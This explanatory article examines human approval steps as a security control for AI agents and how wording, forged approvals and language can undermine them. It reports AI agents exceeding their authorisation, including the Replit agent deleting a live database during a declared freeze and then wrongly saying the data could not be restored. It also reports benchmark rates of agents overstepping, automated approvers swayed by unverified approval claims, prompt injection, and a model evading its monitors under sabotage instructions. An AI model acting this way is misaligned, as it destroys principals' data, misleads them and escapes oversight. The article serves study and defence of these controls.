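# Human approval as a security control for AI agents, and how wording can undermine it

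## What a human approval step is and what it protects against

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can run shell commands, edit files, send email or call a payment service, so its errors can destroy data or spend money. A human approval step makes one of those actions wait until a person, the approver, allows it. The approver is often also the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts, but the two can differ. For example, an engineer may start the agent while a colleague who manages the database decides whether the agent may alter it.

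Coding agents have made human approval steps familiar. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes this default as safe but says it prevents users from starting a large task and walking away. According to Anthropic, interactive terminal sessions in current versions start in a mode where a second AI model reviews the actions, and users who want to decide for themselves can switch to a manual mode.

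### From request to execution

The model cannot act directly on a file or a bank account. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space. The application, an ordinary program around the model, sends the model this message with a list of the available tools and the inputs each one takes. The model replies with a structured request, known as a tool call, which contains the name of a tool (here the shell) and its arguments (here a command that deletes a folder). The folder still exists until the application reads the arguments and runs the command. The application then sends the output back to the model, which either requests another tool or writes its final answer. A long task repeats this loop many times.

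An approval step comes between the model's request for a tool call and the application's execution of it. *Human-in-the-loop*, from the agent framework LangChain, describes a component that checks each tool call against a policy the developer sets. Where the policy requires review, the component halts execution, saves the state of the work and waits for a decision. The application runs the call if the person approves it. If the person refuses, the application can return the refusal to the model in place of a result, and Claude Code also passes on any reason the person typed.

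The approver sees a short prompt. An example in Anthropic's Claude Code documentation contains a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command itself (`npm test`) and a question asking whether to proceed. The user can approve the command once, approve it and stop further prompts for commands of that form, switch to automatic mode, or refuse.

Developers have to build this pause themselves. Anthropic supplies a ready-made loop that runs tools as soon as Claude calls them, but Anthropic's *Tool runner (SDK)* directs developers who need human approval to write their own loop instead. Anthropic runs web searches and some code execution on its own servers, and these operations have usually finished by the time the developer's application receives the response, too late for a person to approve them. Developers therefore have to decide beforehand whether to enable those tools.

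### Instructed and enforced approval

There are two ways to make an agent wait for approval. In an instructed approval, someone writes a sentence such as "ask me before you delete anything" into the model's instructions and relies on the model to follow it. In an enforced approval, the application withholds the action until an answer arrives, whether or not the model asked. When the model follows its instructions, a user cannot tell the two apart. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, where the application enforces the permission rules, and instructions in a prompt influence what Claude tries to do but not what the application allows.

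Instructions work most of the time. OpenAI trains its models to follow a policy on when to seek confirmation while operating a computer, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives scores for three kinds of case. The GPT-5.6 models score between 0.98 and 1.00 on financial transactions, 0.98 or 0.99 on high-stakes communication, and 0.93 or 0.94 on general confirmations. The score for general confirmations has hardly changed over several generations (GPT-5.2 already scored 0.94). A failure rate that looks small for one action can still be a problem over a long task. OpenAI does not define the score, but if it is the share of cases in which the model asked when it should have, an agent scoring 0.93 that meets twenty such cases in a job would ask every time in only about a quarter of jobs (0.93^20 ≈ 0.23). This estimate assumes that the lapses are independent, which they probably aren't, and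 test cases may be harder than everyday ones.

The two arrangements also differ when nobody answers a request for approval. If an unattended Claude Code run starts in manual mode, the application denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or a program supplied by the developer approves it. With only an instruction, the model decides whether to proceed without an answer.

An approval step enforced by a program can still have gaps, mainly actions that its rules fail to recognise as needing approval. An engineer can find and fix these faults in the program. If the step is just an instruction to the agent, the engineer can only reword it and try again.

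### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, an AI agent deleted a company's live database even though it had been told to ask first. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an application on Replit, a platform where users describe the software they want and an agent writes it. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" that Lemkin had declared.

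The instructions were clear. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025) quotes the directive as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", and SaaStr's own account counts eleven separate warnings in capital letters. The quoted wording comes from messages by the agent that Lemkin posted online, and the count comes from Lemkin's side. The deletion itself is better supported, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called it unacceptable.

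Much of the press coverage dwelt on what the agent wrote afterwards. PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* reproduces a list of supposed causes that includes "I panicked instead of thinking". The model generated this list in reply to Lemkin's questions, and it is weak evidence of why the model issued the command. The agent also told him that he could not restore the data. He tried and succeeded, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

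According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to production data while it was still developing the application, and Replit's product gave users no way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July and wrote that the agent broke it within seconds. His freeze was only an instruction in a conversation. If the application had held back destructive database commands until he clicked a button, the model's failure to ask would have done no damage.

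Replit's main remedy was another kind of control, a boundary, which limits what the agent can reach whether or not anyone is watching. Within days the company began to separate development databases from production ones, and Replit now describes this separation in its documentation as the arrangement for published applications. Course slides from UT Austin reduce the distinction between boundaries and approval to two questions, "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" A boundary is the better protection for anything the agent never needs to touch. Approval is for actions that the agent may legitimately need to take but that a person should decide on one at a time.

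### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection, and a misaligned model. Anthropic says the defence against all four is to block the action. But someone first has to recognise that the action should be blocked, and a human approver is much better placed to do this for some causes than for others.

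An approval step works best against overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal but goes further towards it than the user would allow. In one case that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked for a clean-up of old branches (parallel versions of a body of code), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Only the user knows which they meant, and a prompt that displays the exact deletion lets them decide whether to allow it. Such prompts are still needed as models improve. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6's successor is better at staying within authorised scope.

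In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how far an action's consequences reach. For example, it might mistake a shared resource for a test copy, or cancel the wrong person's job because the name looked similar. An approver helps only by knowing something the agent doesn't. In the Replit case, SaaStr admits that its team had never imagined the preview and production databases were the same, so Lemkin might well have approved a request to reset "the preview database". To catch such an error, the approval prompt has to show the true target and what depends on it, and this information has to come from somewhere other than the agent's mistaken belief.

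Prompt injection is an attack in which somebody hides instructions in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or a file, to divert it from its principal's task. It shows the weakness of instructed approval most clearly, because the attacker has diverted the same model that is supposed to ask for approval. An enforced step sits outside the model, so it still stops the action and gives the approver a fair chance of noticing a payment or an upload unrelated to the task. That chance shrinks if the attacker's text has also influenced the explanation that the approver reads. Models have become far more resistant to these attacks. On OpenAI's internal tests of attacks through third-party content, the rate of successful defence rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, so failures fell from about one attempt in 27 to about one in 480. But an agent that reads untrusted pages all day may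 still face many attempts, and attackers can choose which agents to target.

A misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own, is the hardest case for an approval step. An enforced step blocks a plainly harmful action whatever the model's motive. But the approver sees one action at a time, and such a model would have reason to choose steps that look innocent individually or that never trigger a prompt. Anthropic wrote in its account of auto mode that it did not then see this kind of misalignment in practice. OpenAI's September 2026 card reports that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI uses "misaligned" for a wider range of conduct, including some that Anthropic would call overeagerness. OpenAI also found that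 Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers instructed it to carry out sabotage. Those monitors read the model's reasoning as well as its actions, so they have more information than a person clicking through prompts.

### What must hold for an approval to work

A human approval stops a dangerous action only if five conditions hold together.

1. **The agent asks.** Either the model raises the question or, more dependably, the application raises it regardless of the model. At Replit this condition failed, and so the other four never came into play.

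2. **The answer comes from someone entitled to give it.** An agent reads a great deal of text, and some of it may assert that approval exists. Such a claimed approval is not the same thing as permission from the principal. The confusion can arise without any attacker: when one agent hands work to another, Anthropic notes, the first agent's instruction occupies the place of the user's message, and the task looks fully authorised to the second.

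3. **The approval covers this action.** Every approval has a scope, that is, the actions, targets, amounts and period to which it applies. Permission to run the tests does not extend to deploying the software, even if both belong to the same job and the user plainly wants the job finished.

4. **The approver sees the real action.** Software that the agent cannot alter may build the prompt from the actual command, which makes it a trusted display. Or the agent may supply the description itself, and then the approver is judging the agent's account of the action. The two kinds of prompt can look identical on a screen.

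5. **The approver judges it well.** The person needs enough knowledge to recognise a bad action, enough time to look, and some remaining inclination to say no. Users of Claude Code accept 93% of manual prompts, by Anthropic's count, a figure that cannot by itself separate careful agreement from habit, because most of the proposed actions may have been perfectly harmless.

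## Why an agent can mistake wording for approval

An agent working under an instructed approval has to judge for itself, from the text it reads, whether it already has permission. The principal's "yes" adds a few words to that long text, and the model's next action depends on how it interprets all of it. The model has no separate switch for approval that only the principal can set.

### How everything arrives as text

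Suppose a developer instructs an agent to ask before it deletes a folder, and a user asks the agent to free some disk space. The agent lists folders, opens files, reads a ticket in which colleagues discuss the clean-up, and writes notes to itself. Before each step, the application joins all this material into a single sequence and sends it to the model. Labels called role tags mark which parts come from the developer, the user, the tools and the model itself. Model developers train models to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's, and to treat tool output as information, never as instructions.

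The application has a record of which words the user typed, but the model has only a label marking them, and that label competes with everything else about the text. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measured how much the label counts. The researchers put identical passages of web text under each label in turn and trained a simple classifier to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. They then relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. Messages that sounded like a user's still mostly registered as the user's. Across four models, the classifier gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text was the user's, and at most 20% that it was tool output.

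How strongly planted text registers as the user's also predicts whether an attack succeeds. In 1,000 attempts to divert an agent through a web page, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the planted text registered least strongly as the user's and 70% when it registered most strongly. The four models had 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger ones may be better at distinguishing who is speaking. Ye and colleagues also found that the later a passage appears in the developer's instructions, the less it registers as the developer's, which could weaken an approval rule near the end of a long prompt.

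Software can mislabel the source of text before the model reads it. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* that smolagents, a framework for building agents, passes tool output to the model as a user message by default. They also cite a bug report about Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in which a summary of the earlier conversation presented the assistant's own plan as the user's authorisation, with no attacker involved.

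The model has to infer from this mixture whether the deletion was approved, rather than look it up in a record. When a sentence is ambiguous, often only one reading lets the work continue. Here the model has a reason to conclude that it has approval, because deleting the folder finishes the job.

### Six messages about one folder

Philosophers of language use the term "speech act" for something a person does by saying something, such as asking, promising or giving permission. Giving permission changes what the listener may do, unlike describing a permission or asking about one. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, similarly requires someone with the right to assent to express that assent. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI agents the American Law Institute's definition, in which the principal "manifests assent"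 to the agent's acting on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

Suppose a user called Maya has told her agent to ask before it deletes any folder. The agent reports that a folder named `old-exports` takes up 40 gigabytes and looks unused. Any of six messages might come next.

| Message | What it does | Does it authorise deleting `old-exports`? |
|---|---|---|
| Maya: "Does anyone still use old-exports?" | Asks for information | No |
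| Maya: "OK, thanks." | Acknowledges the report | No |
| A colleague, in the ticket: "Maya's manager has agreed to this." | Reports a permission that someone else may have given | No, but it is a reason to ask Maya |
| Maya: "Yes, if last night's backup worked." | Gives permission on a condition | Only once the agent has confirmed that the backup worked |
| Maya: "Just get on with it." | Urges the agent to hurry | No |
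| Maya: "Yes, delete old-exports." | Permits the named deletion | Yes |

The impatient message is the hardest of these to interpret. Maya may be tired of questions and want to drop her rule, or she may equally mean that the agent should carry on scanning the disk. Her complaint is too vague to override an explicit rule, so the agent should keep to the rule and ask her one clear question. If the agent had already asked "Shall I delete old-exports?", the same message, or just "OK", would amount to a yes. The meaning of a short reply depends mostly on the question before it, so an agent that asks about one named action gets answers it can interpret.

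When an agent bundles several actions into one question, it can mistake approval of one for approval of all. If the agent writes that it will clear a cache and also delete `old-exports`, and Maya replies "Sure", she may have been thinking only of the cache. Zhang and colleagues wrote rules to prevent this in their experiments on agents. Their simulated user splits such a message into its parts, accepts those within the task and explicitly refuses the rest, which real users rarely do.

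The conditional yes depends on a fact outside the conversation, so the agent has to check the backup log. It can't rely on the fact that backups usually succeed or that Maya sounded confident. If it can't access the log, it has to go back to her.

The colleague's message in the ticket is a claimed approval. It may be true, but it would read the same if the manager had agreed to something else, if the colleague had misunderstood, or if nobody had spoken to the manager. If Maya herself had written it in answer to a question about the deletion, she would probably have meant yes.

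### Claims that nobody has checked

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, tested how much a claim of this kind sways automated approvers, models that decide on an agent's actions in place of a person. Each approver read a proposed action with a short note attached, written in one of four versions, and had to approve or refuse the action. Hu wrote 40 risky actions for which the right answer depends on authorisation, such as issuing a $480 refund or restarting a production database, and 16 harmless ones for comparison. An approver should refuse or escalate a risky action if it has only an assertion to go on.

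- **No claim:** the note contains nothing about authorisation.
- **Marked unverified:** the note attributes to a planning agent the claim that the action is authorised, with a label warning that the claim is unverified.
- **Marker lost:** the note contains the claim alone, without the label or the attribution.
- **Verified:** a label describes the authorisation as verified.

The main measure, which Hu calls the status-loss effect, is the rise in approval from the second version to the third. The table gives the average approval rates for the risky actions in per cent, and the effect in percentage points with its 95% interval. For the two hosted models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, Hu sampled five answers per action and reports no intervals.

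| Approver | No claim | Marked unverified | Marker lost | Verified | Status-loss effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67.3 | 78.1 | 85.4 | 80.6 | +7.3 (5.8 to 8.8) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.0 | 83.0 | 91.1 | 95.0 | +8.1 (6.5 to 9.6) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0 | 99.4 | 99.8 | 100.0 | +0.4 (0.0 to 1.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5 | 49.5 | 87.9 | 93.5 | +38.4 (26.8 to 50.5) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1 | 8.9 | 97.5 | 97.8 | +88.6 (81.2 to 94.6) |
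| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3 | 5.2 | 60.1 | 60.9 | +54.9 (45.0 to 64.0) |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) |
| OLMo-2-7B | 30.4 | 64.8 | 87.6 | 86.3 | +22.8 (18.2 to 27.8) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 | 88.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 | +11.0 (3.7 to 20.2) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5 | 6.0 | 98.5 | 100.0 | +92.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0 | 48.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | +51.5 |

Five of the approvers (the two largest Qwen models, Llama and both hosted models) approved far more often without the warning. Qwen2.5-14B went from refusing nearly everything to approving nearly everything. The small effects for most of the other models are not reassuring, because those models mostly approved even when the warning was visible. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the risky actions when the note contained no claim, and 99.4% when it contained a claim explicitly marked as unverified.

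A bare claim also worked about as well as one labeled "verified". In all nine open-weight models, the two approval rates were within six points of each other. But the label was only a word in the note, so a cautious approver would have had little reason to trust it either.

The warning seems to act more as a general alarm than as information about permission. Four of the five responsive models approved fewer risky actions with a flagged claim than with no claim. Llama also approved fewer harmless actions, 40% with the warning in the note and 70% without it. Naming the source of a claim is a weaker signal than the warning. When Hu replaced the warning with a phrase attributing the claim to the requester, a compressed copy of Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the risky actions, compared with 16% with the warning.

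In Hu's closest match to the message about Maya's manager, models judged requests from two public test sets with a note that a supervisor had authorised the action. Averaged over nine open-weight models, the note raised approval of harmful requests from 15.6% to 29.8% on WildGuard, a set of 754 harmful prompts, and from 53.0% to 73.5% on ATBench, a set of 250 unsafe tool uses. Every model's average approval rate rose. No supervisor's agreement could justify some of these requests, such as those for help stealing employees' passwords.

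Warnings of this kind get lost in ordinary office-style handoffs. Hu had models summarise notes that contained a flagged claim, or compress them for storage in an agent's memory. The summarisers completely lost the warning's meaning in 10% to 13% of their outputs, and the five memory compressors did so in 36% to 90%. When a summariser, a memory compressor and an approver worked in a chain, the approval rate for risky actions was 57% to 81%, but it was 5% or less when the approver saw the original warning. Another summariser kept the warning's wording 98% of the time, yet the approval rate was still 43% to 48%. Its summaries often stated the authorisation first and put the caveat last, where it no longer clearly applied to the claim.

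The open-weight models in the main test have at most 14 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, so these percentages may not apply to the agents people use now. However, DeepSeek-V4-Flash is newer and shows the largest effect in the table. There is also a little evidence against this effect. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) found that five chat models all rejected a bare claim of identity. Three later accepted it on text alone, but the two that were asked about permissions reported no change.

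### Overstepping without an attacker

Agents also exceed their permission when nobody has lied to them. Zhang and colleagues' test, AuthorizationBench, starts from 44 documented cases in which an agent did something its principal had not authorised. In one task, the principal asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. The agent finds the right fix, but in the process it posts sensitive code to the forum through the principal's account.

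The researchers expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks in ten areas of life and work. For each task, they wrote down the principal's instruction, what counted as finishing, and which actions were unauthorised. They ran the tasks in a simulated environment where the agent could finish without overstepping, but nothing in the environment blocked it from overstepping. Four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3) attempted every task at low and high reasoning effort in three different agent programs, for a total of 6,864 runs. A fifth model judged the results, and its verdicts on overstepping matched a human's in 97 of a sample of 100 runs.

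Agents acted outside their authorisation in 19.2% of the runs, and in 19.1% of the runs where they completed the task. Across the 24 combinations of model, effort and program, the overall rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%. Zhang and colleagues designed every task around a pressure to overstep, which everyday errands will often lack. Their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what they allowed is therefore too strong. The 19.2% figure is better evidence of how agents respond to that pressure than of how often they overstep in everyday use.

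The benchmark covers fourteen pressures. Five come from the principal's own instructions or settings:

- a request whose extent is unclear
- a phrase with two plausible meanings
- an old instruction that no longer applies
- goals that conflict without a ranking
- two authorisations that contradict each other

Nine come from the agent's surroundings:

- information left over from another session
- so much material that an early restriction gets lost
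- a tempting item just outside the task
- a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden shortcut
- a technical system that has changed since someone wrote its documentation
- a change in social circumstances that makes a once-acceptable action inappropriate
- a person without authority who makes the forbidden action sound reasonable
- a malicious document that commands the action
- a forged policy or approval

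Zhang and colleagues compared benign pressure with malicious injection in 87 pairs of tasks, using the same setting for both tasks in a pair. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under benign pressure and 17.6% under malicious injection (p = 0.002). All four models overstepped more often under benign pressure, although the difference for GLM 5.3 was not statistically significant. Models probably overstep less under injection because developers have trained them heavily to notice injected commands, while a loosely worded request from the real user looks like any other work. The researchers tested only injections they wrote themselves, and an attacker who kept adjusting the text might succeed much more often.

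Failure to recognise danger does not fully explain why the agents overstepped. Another 91 pairs varied whether the unauthorised action directly harmed safety or privacy. The agents overstepped 17.9% of the time with harm and 20.8% without, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.12). A model may have learned to avoid harmful results without learning that archiving somebody's email also requires permission.

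Agents could contact the simulated user at any time, and in 31.8% of runs they did so before finishing. Claude Sonnet 5 asked in 45.6% of its runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 8.3%. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they asked and 21.6% of the runs where they didn't. After adjustment for model, program, reasoning effort and area, asking was associated with 40% lower odds of overstepping (odds ratio 0.60, 95% interval 0.48 to 0.75).

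The questions may not have caused the improvement. Agents that ask may already be more cautious, and some tasks that prompt questions may also be easier to keep within bounds. The simulated user also knew exactly what it wanted and never tired of answering. Even so, one run in seven went out of bounds after the agent had consulted this user, who would have refused the unauthorised action if asked about it. Asking helps only if the agent asks about the right action and respects the answer.

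### What text alone cannot settle

Some of these mistakes are misreadings, and a better reader would make fewer. But every reader faces a limit with forged approvals. Fei and colleagues prove this limit for what they call a text-only pipeline, an authoriser whose only information about who wrote which words is the words themselves.

Consider a record that the authoriser relies on, such as a notice giving a payee's account number. Let g be the probability that the authoriser allows a payment to that account when a legitimate source wrote the record, and f the probability when an attacker did. Let d be the total variation distance between the texts that the authoriser would see in the two cases. This distance is 0 if both cases produce every possible text equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same text. The theorem is

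g − f ≤ d.

The authoriser sees only the text, so its probability of allowing the payment depends on the text and not on who wrote it. Changing the author only changes how often each text appears. The approval rates for genuine and forged records can therefore differ by at most d, the distance between the two distributions of texts. If d is 0.1 and the authoriser accepts 95% of genuine records, it must accept at least 85% of forged ones. An ideal authoriser could reach this bound, but it would need to know exactly how likely each source is to produce each text.

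If the forgery is a perfect imitation, d is zero and the authoriser accepts forged records as often as genuine ones. This result also assumes that the attacker writes in the format of legitimate records, with values distributed as theirs are, and that nothing else in the text depends on who wrote the record. Real attackers often fail at this, and an alert model can detect a clumsy forgery. A planted instruction is easier to detect because ordinary documents seldom address commands to an AI agent. In Fei and colleagues' tests of conversation summaries, newer models flagged nearly all injected instructions but mostly left false data unflagged.

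The proof isn't specific to payments, so it also applies to the message in Maya's ticket. A colleague could write the same sentence whether or not they had spoken to the manager. Even with a longer prompt or a more capable model, the agent would have only that sentence to go on.

Getting around the limit requires giving the authoriser information about origin that the attacker can't write. Role labels provide some of this information before any summary is made, because they separate the user's words from a tool's output, but they don't separate a genuine document from a forged one that arrives through the same tool. Fei and colleagues prove that if software authenticates the user's messages on arrival and derives permissions from those alone, an attacker can block the permissions but can't shape them. This protects a payee the user has named. If the user instead asks the agent to pay whatever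 account appears on an invoice, the limit still applies until something authenticates the invoice's source.

### Whether training or reasoning would solve the problem

AuthorizationBench, a fairly direct test of whether thinking longer prevents these errors, found no significant difference between low and high reasoning effort. Agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort (p = 0.77 in a paired comparison). Among the twelve combinations of model and program, the change ranged from 5.9 points better to 5.6 points worse, and none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Higher effort sometimes just led agents to take more actions. When a user asked for this quarter's target figure, Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort searched outside its workspace and read a private finance file before it ran out of steps.

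Telling the model to be stricter also gives mixed results. Hu instructed the models to count only explicitly verified authorisation. This removed the status-loss effect in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, increased it in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and made Llama refuse many harmless requests even when the note described them as verified.

The case for training is stronger. The improvement OpenAI reported in GPT-6 Astra's resistance to injected instructions is large enough to prevent real damage. Ye and colleagues doubt that such progress will generalise. They distinguish models that recognise where text came from, and so ignore commands in a web page however they are worded, from models that have memorised what attacks look like. They argue that current defences rely mostly on memorisation, which would explain why human testers often break models that score almost perfectly on standard tests. A model that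 has learned to treat every request to upload a file as suspicious must also treat the user's own requests that way, so its assessment of what looks safe replaces the user's decision.

The measurements come from four mid-sized models, so they don't establish how GPT-6 Astra achieves its score. The score doesn't establish this either, because a model could do well by memorising the tested attacks or by tracking who is speaking.

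Training should help most where the principal's own words already contain the answer. A model can learn that "OK, thanks" is not permission and that it should ask when a request is unclear. The spread between models on AuthorizationBench, from 15.4% to 23.7% when averaged over programs and effort levels, suggests there is room to improve. The surrounding software also matters. On the same tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in about 14% of runs in two of the agent programs and 18.9% in the third.

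## How the language of a conversation affects the checks

Maya and her agent wrote to each other in English. If she worked in Hindi or Japanese, her rule and answers would reach the agent in that language or through a translation, and a check that works in English might fail.

Developers build most of these checks in English. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, point out that automated approvers come with English instructions, and that developers train and test the specialised ones on English material. Keyword rules are narrower still, because a program that checks for "yes" or "go ahead" will miss consent typed in Turkish. The test software that Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lumen-bench*, for example, recognises a message to a reporting office by searching the recipient's name for "hr", "compliance", "legal", "auditor",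 "emergency" or the Portuguese "ouvidoria" (an ombudsman's office), so it would miss a department with a Hindi name.

### Words that mean both "yes" and "I'm listening"

In many languages, people use short words like the English "OK" either to give permission or just to show attention. Japanese *hai* can mean "yes", but people also say it to show they are following a conversation. Hindi *achchha*, literally "good", can signal acceptance of a proposal or just mean "I see". In speech, tone and timing help listeners tell these uses apart, but typed replies lack both cues.

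Translation can resolve the ambiguity wrongly. Suppose the agent reports in Japanese that `old-exports` looks unused, and Maya types *hai* to acknowledge the message. If the software translates this as "yes", her acknowledgement becomes permission, and anyone who later reads the English log will see no sign of doubt. "OK" would have kept the ambiguity. "I see" would have been right here, but it would have erased her consent if the agent had asked whether to delete the folder. Software that translates one message at a time can't choose well, because the right translation depends on what the agent said before.

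Nobody seems to have published a direct test of how agents interpret approval wording in different languages. Researchers could ask speakers of several languages the same question, have native speakers judge which replies grant permission, and count how often an agent acts on replies that don't. The closest evidence comes from three 2026 studies that vary the language of the request rather than the approval.

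### Harmful requests outside English

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, tested how models decide for themselves whether to use a tool. They gave ten models 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a web page that would help someone carry it out. Each model was instructed to judge whether fetching a page was appropriate and safe. The researchers kept these instructions in English and translated the requests into six other languages.

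On average, the models called the tool for 46.9% of the harmful requests in English and 67.4% in the other languages. The table gives the rates in per cent. Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole have much less text on the web than Chinese and Hindi.

| Models | English | Chinese and Hindi | Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four open-weight, 3 to 14 billion parameters | 61.7 | 75.6 | 92.1 |
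| Two open-weight, 27 to 31 billion parameters | 33.1 | 41.0 | 39.9 |
| Four closed-weight | 39.1 | 43.7 | 70.9 |
| All ten | 46.9 | 55.9 | 73.2 |

Every model's average rose, but Claude Sonnet 4 called the tool slightly less often in Chinese and Hindi than in English.

A model that simply used tools more in other languages would produce the same pattern, so Nawal and colleagues also tested harmless requests to summarise a page. The four closed-weight models fetched the page for about 95% of these in both English and Igbo, but their rate for harmful requests rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo, so they were worse at separating the two kinds of request in Igbo. Poor translation doesn't explain much of the rise either. When the researchers kept only the Igbo requests that passed their strictest check of meaning, the increase across all ten models was 23.3 percentage points, compared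 with 27.5 for the full set.

Translating the system prompt and tool descriptions into the user's language made the four closed-weight models call the tool for harmful requests even more often, by 5.8 to 12.1 points depending on the language. Developers who localise an agent's safety instructions therefore need to test them again.

The smallest models failed in another way, by misunderstanding requests. When Nawal and colleagues asked them to summarise the goal of each request, they succeeded for 99.2% of the English requests but only 10.0% to 48.4% in the four languages with less web text. After fetching the pages, these models also gave fewer harmful answers in those languages, largely because they misunderstood the requests or produced nothing usable. A developer who counted only harmful answers could mistake this for caution. An agent that has misunderstood a request is also less able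 to ask the user a sensible question about it.

The experiment measured whether a model fetches a page, a much smaller step than deleting a folder, and it did not involve human approval. The closed-weight models it tested (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1) are no longer the strongest available. No native speakers checked the translated requests.

### Automated approvers and translated requests

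An automated approver usually reads the user's request together with the agent's history and the proposed action. Demirkiran and Ernstberger changed only the request. They took 1,220 proposed actions, 868 safe and 352 unsafe, from simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, and translated the users' 58 instructions into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic. To measure how much each approver's verdicts varied without a change of language, they also reworded the instructions in English in six ways and made one version that differed only in its spacing.

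The researchers ran 19 approvers, and the table shows five of them. The catch rate is the share of unsafe actions that the approver refused, and a false refusal is a refusal of a safe action. The English figures are percentages. The changes for German, Turkish and Amharic, listed in that order, are in percentage points. They did not run Claude Sonnet 5 on Amharic.

| Approver | Catch rate in English | Change in catch rate | False refusals in English | Change in false refusals |
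|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.7 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8 | −0.2, −0.4 | 7.2 | −0.1, +0.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 97.7 | 0.0, +0.3, +1.7 | 33.8 | +4.7, +4.1, +5.0 |
| TS-Guard 7.6B | 89.2 | −2.6, −3.1, +0.3 | 7.1 | +3.6, +2.8, +1.8 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.0 | −3.1, −4.3, −7.4 | 17.2 | −0.7, −0.6, −1.4 |

The language of the conversation hardly affected the strongest models. Open-weight models of 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to refuse more safe actions, which is inconvenient but doesn't let an attack through. The catch rate fell by a statistically significant amount only in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Nemotron Nano 9B would be a poor choice in any language, because it missed nearly half the unsafe actions even in English.

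Approvers built specially for judging agents changed their verdicts most. One of them, ShieldAgent, reversed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili, compared with 1.6% when only the spacing changed. Its accuracy improved, because it refused fewer safe actions and caught about as many unsafe ones. But a developer who had tested it only in English would not know how it behaved in Swahili. Rewording the request in English mattered less. For every general-purpose model, the reversal rate was at most 1.4 percentage points higher than for the spacing change.

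Some severe failures don't show up in these averages. For a request to find a highly rated hotel in Paris, TS-Guard refused 12% of the actions when the request was in English and 92% when it was in Turkish. Several approvers had trouble with long requests that contained several numbered tasks. Demirkiran and Ernstberger suggest translating such requests as a low-effort test before deployment, and including a language with little training data.

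Gemini 3.8 Flash's perfect stability offers limited reassurance because the model could recognise these attacks from the agent's history and the proposed action alone. It gave the same verdict in all 3,660 comparisons when the researchers removed the user's request altogether. But no approver can establish whether Maya permitted the deletion of `old-exports` without reading what she wrote. The researchers also barred their translations from adding any wording about permission, urgency or scope. Their results therefore concern the recognition of dangerous actions and do not show whether the same models would understand a Turkish "yes".

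### Claimed approvals in five languages

Bonás and colleagues come closer to testing approval wording, because some of their requests include a claim of approval. They wrote 108 plainly unethical workplace requests in Portuguese, such as excluding women from a shortlist, and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to translate them into English, Spanish, Mandarin and Hindi. Each request had six versions, one plain and five with an added sentence of social pressure. They gave every version to 30 models with 21 ordinary office tools, both with and without an instruction to refuse harmful requests. This made 194,400 trials, and another model judged whether the tool calls carried out the harm.

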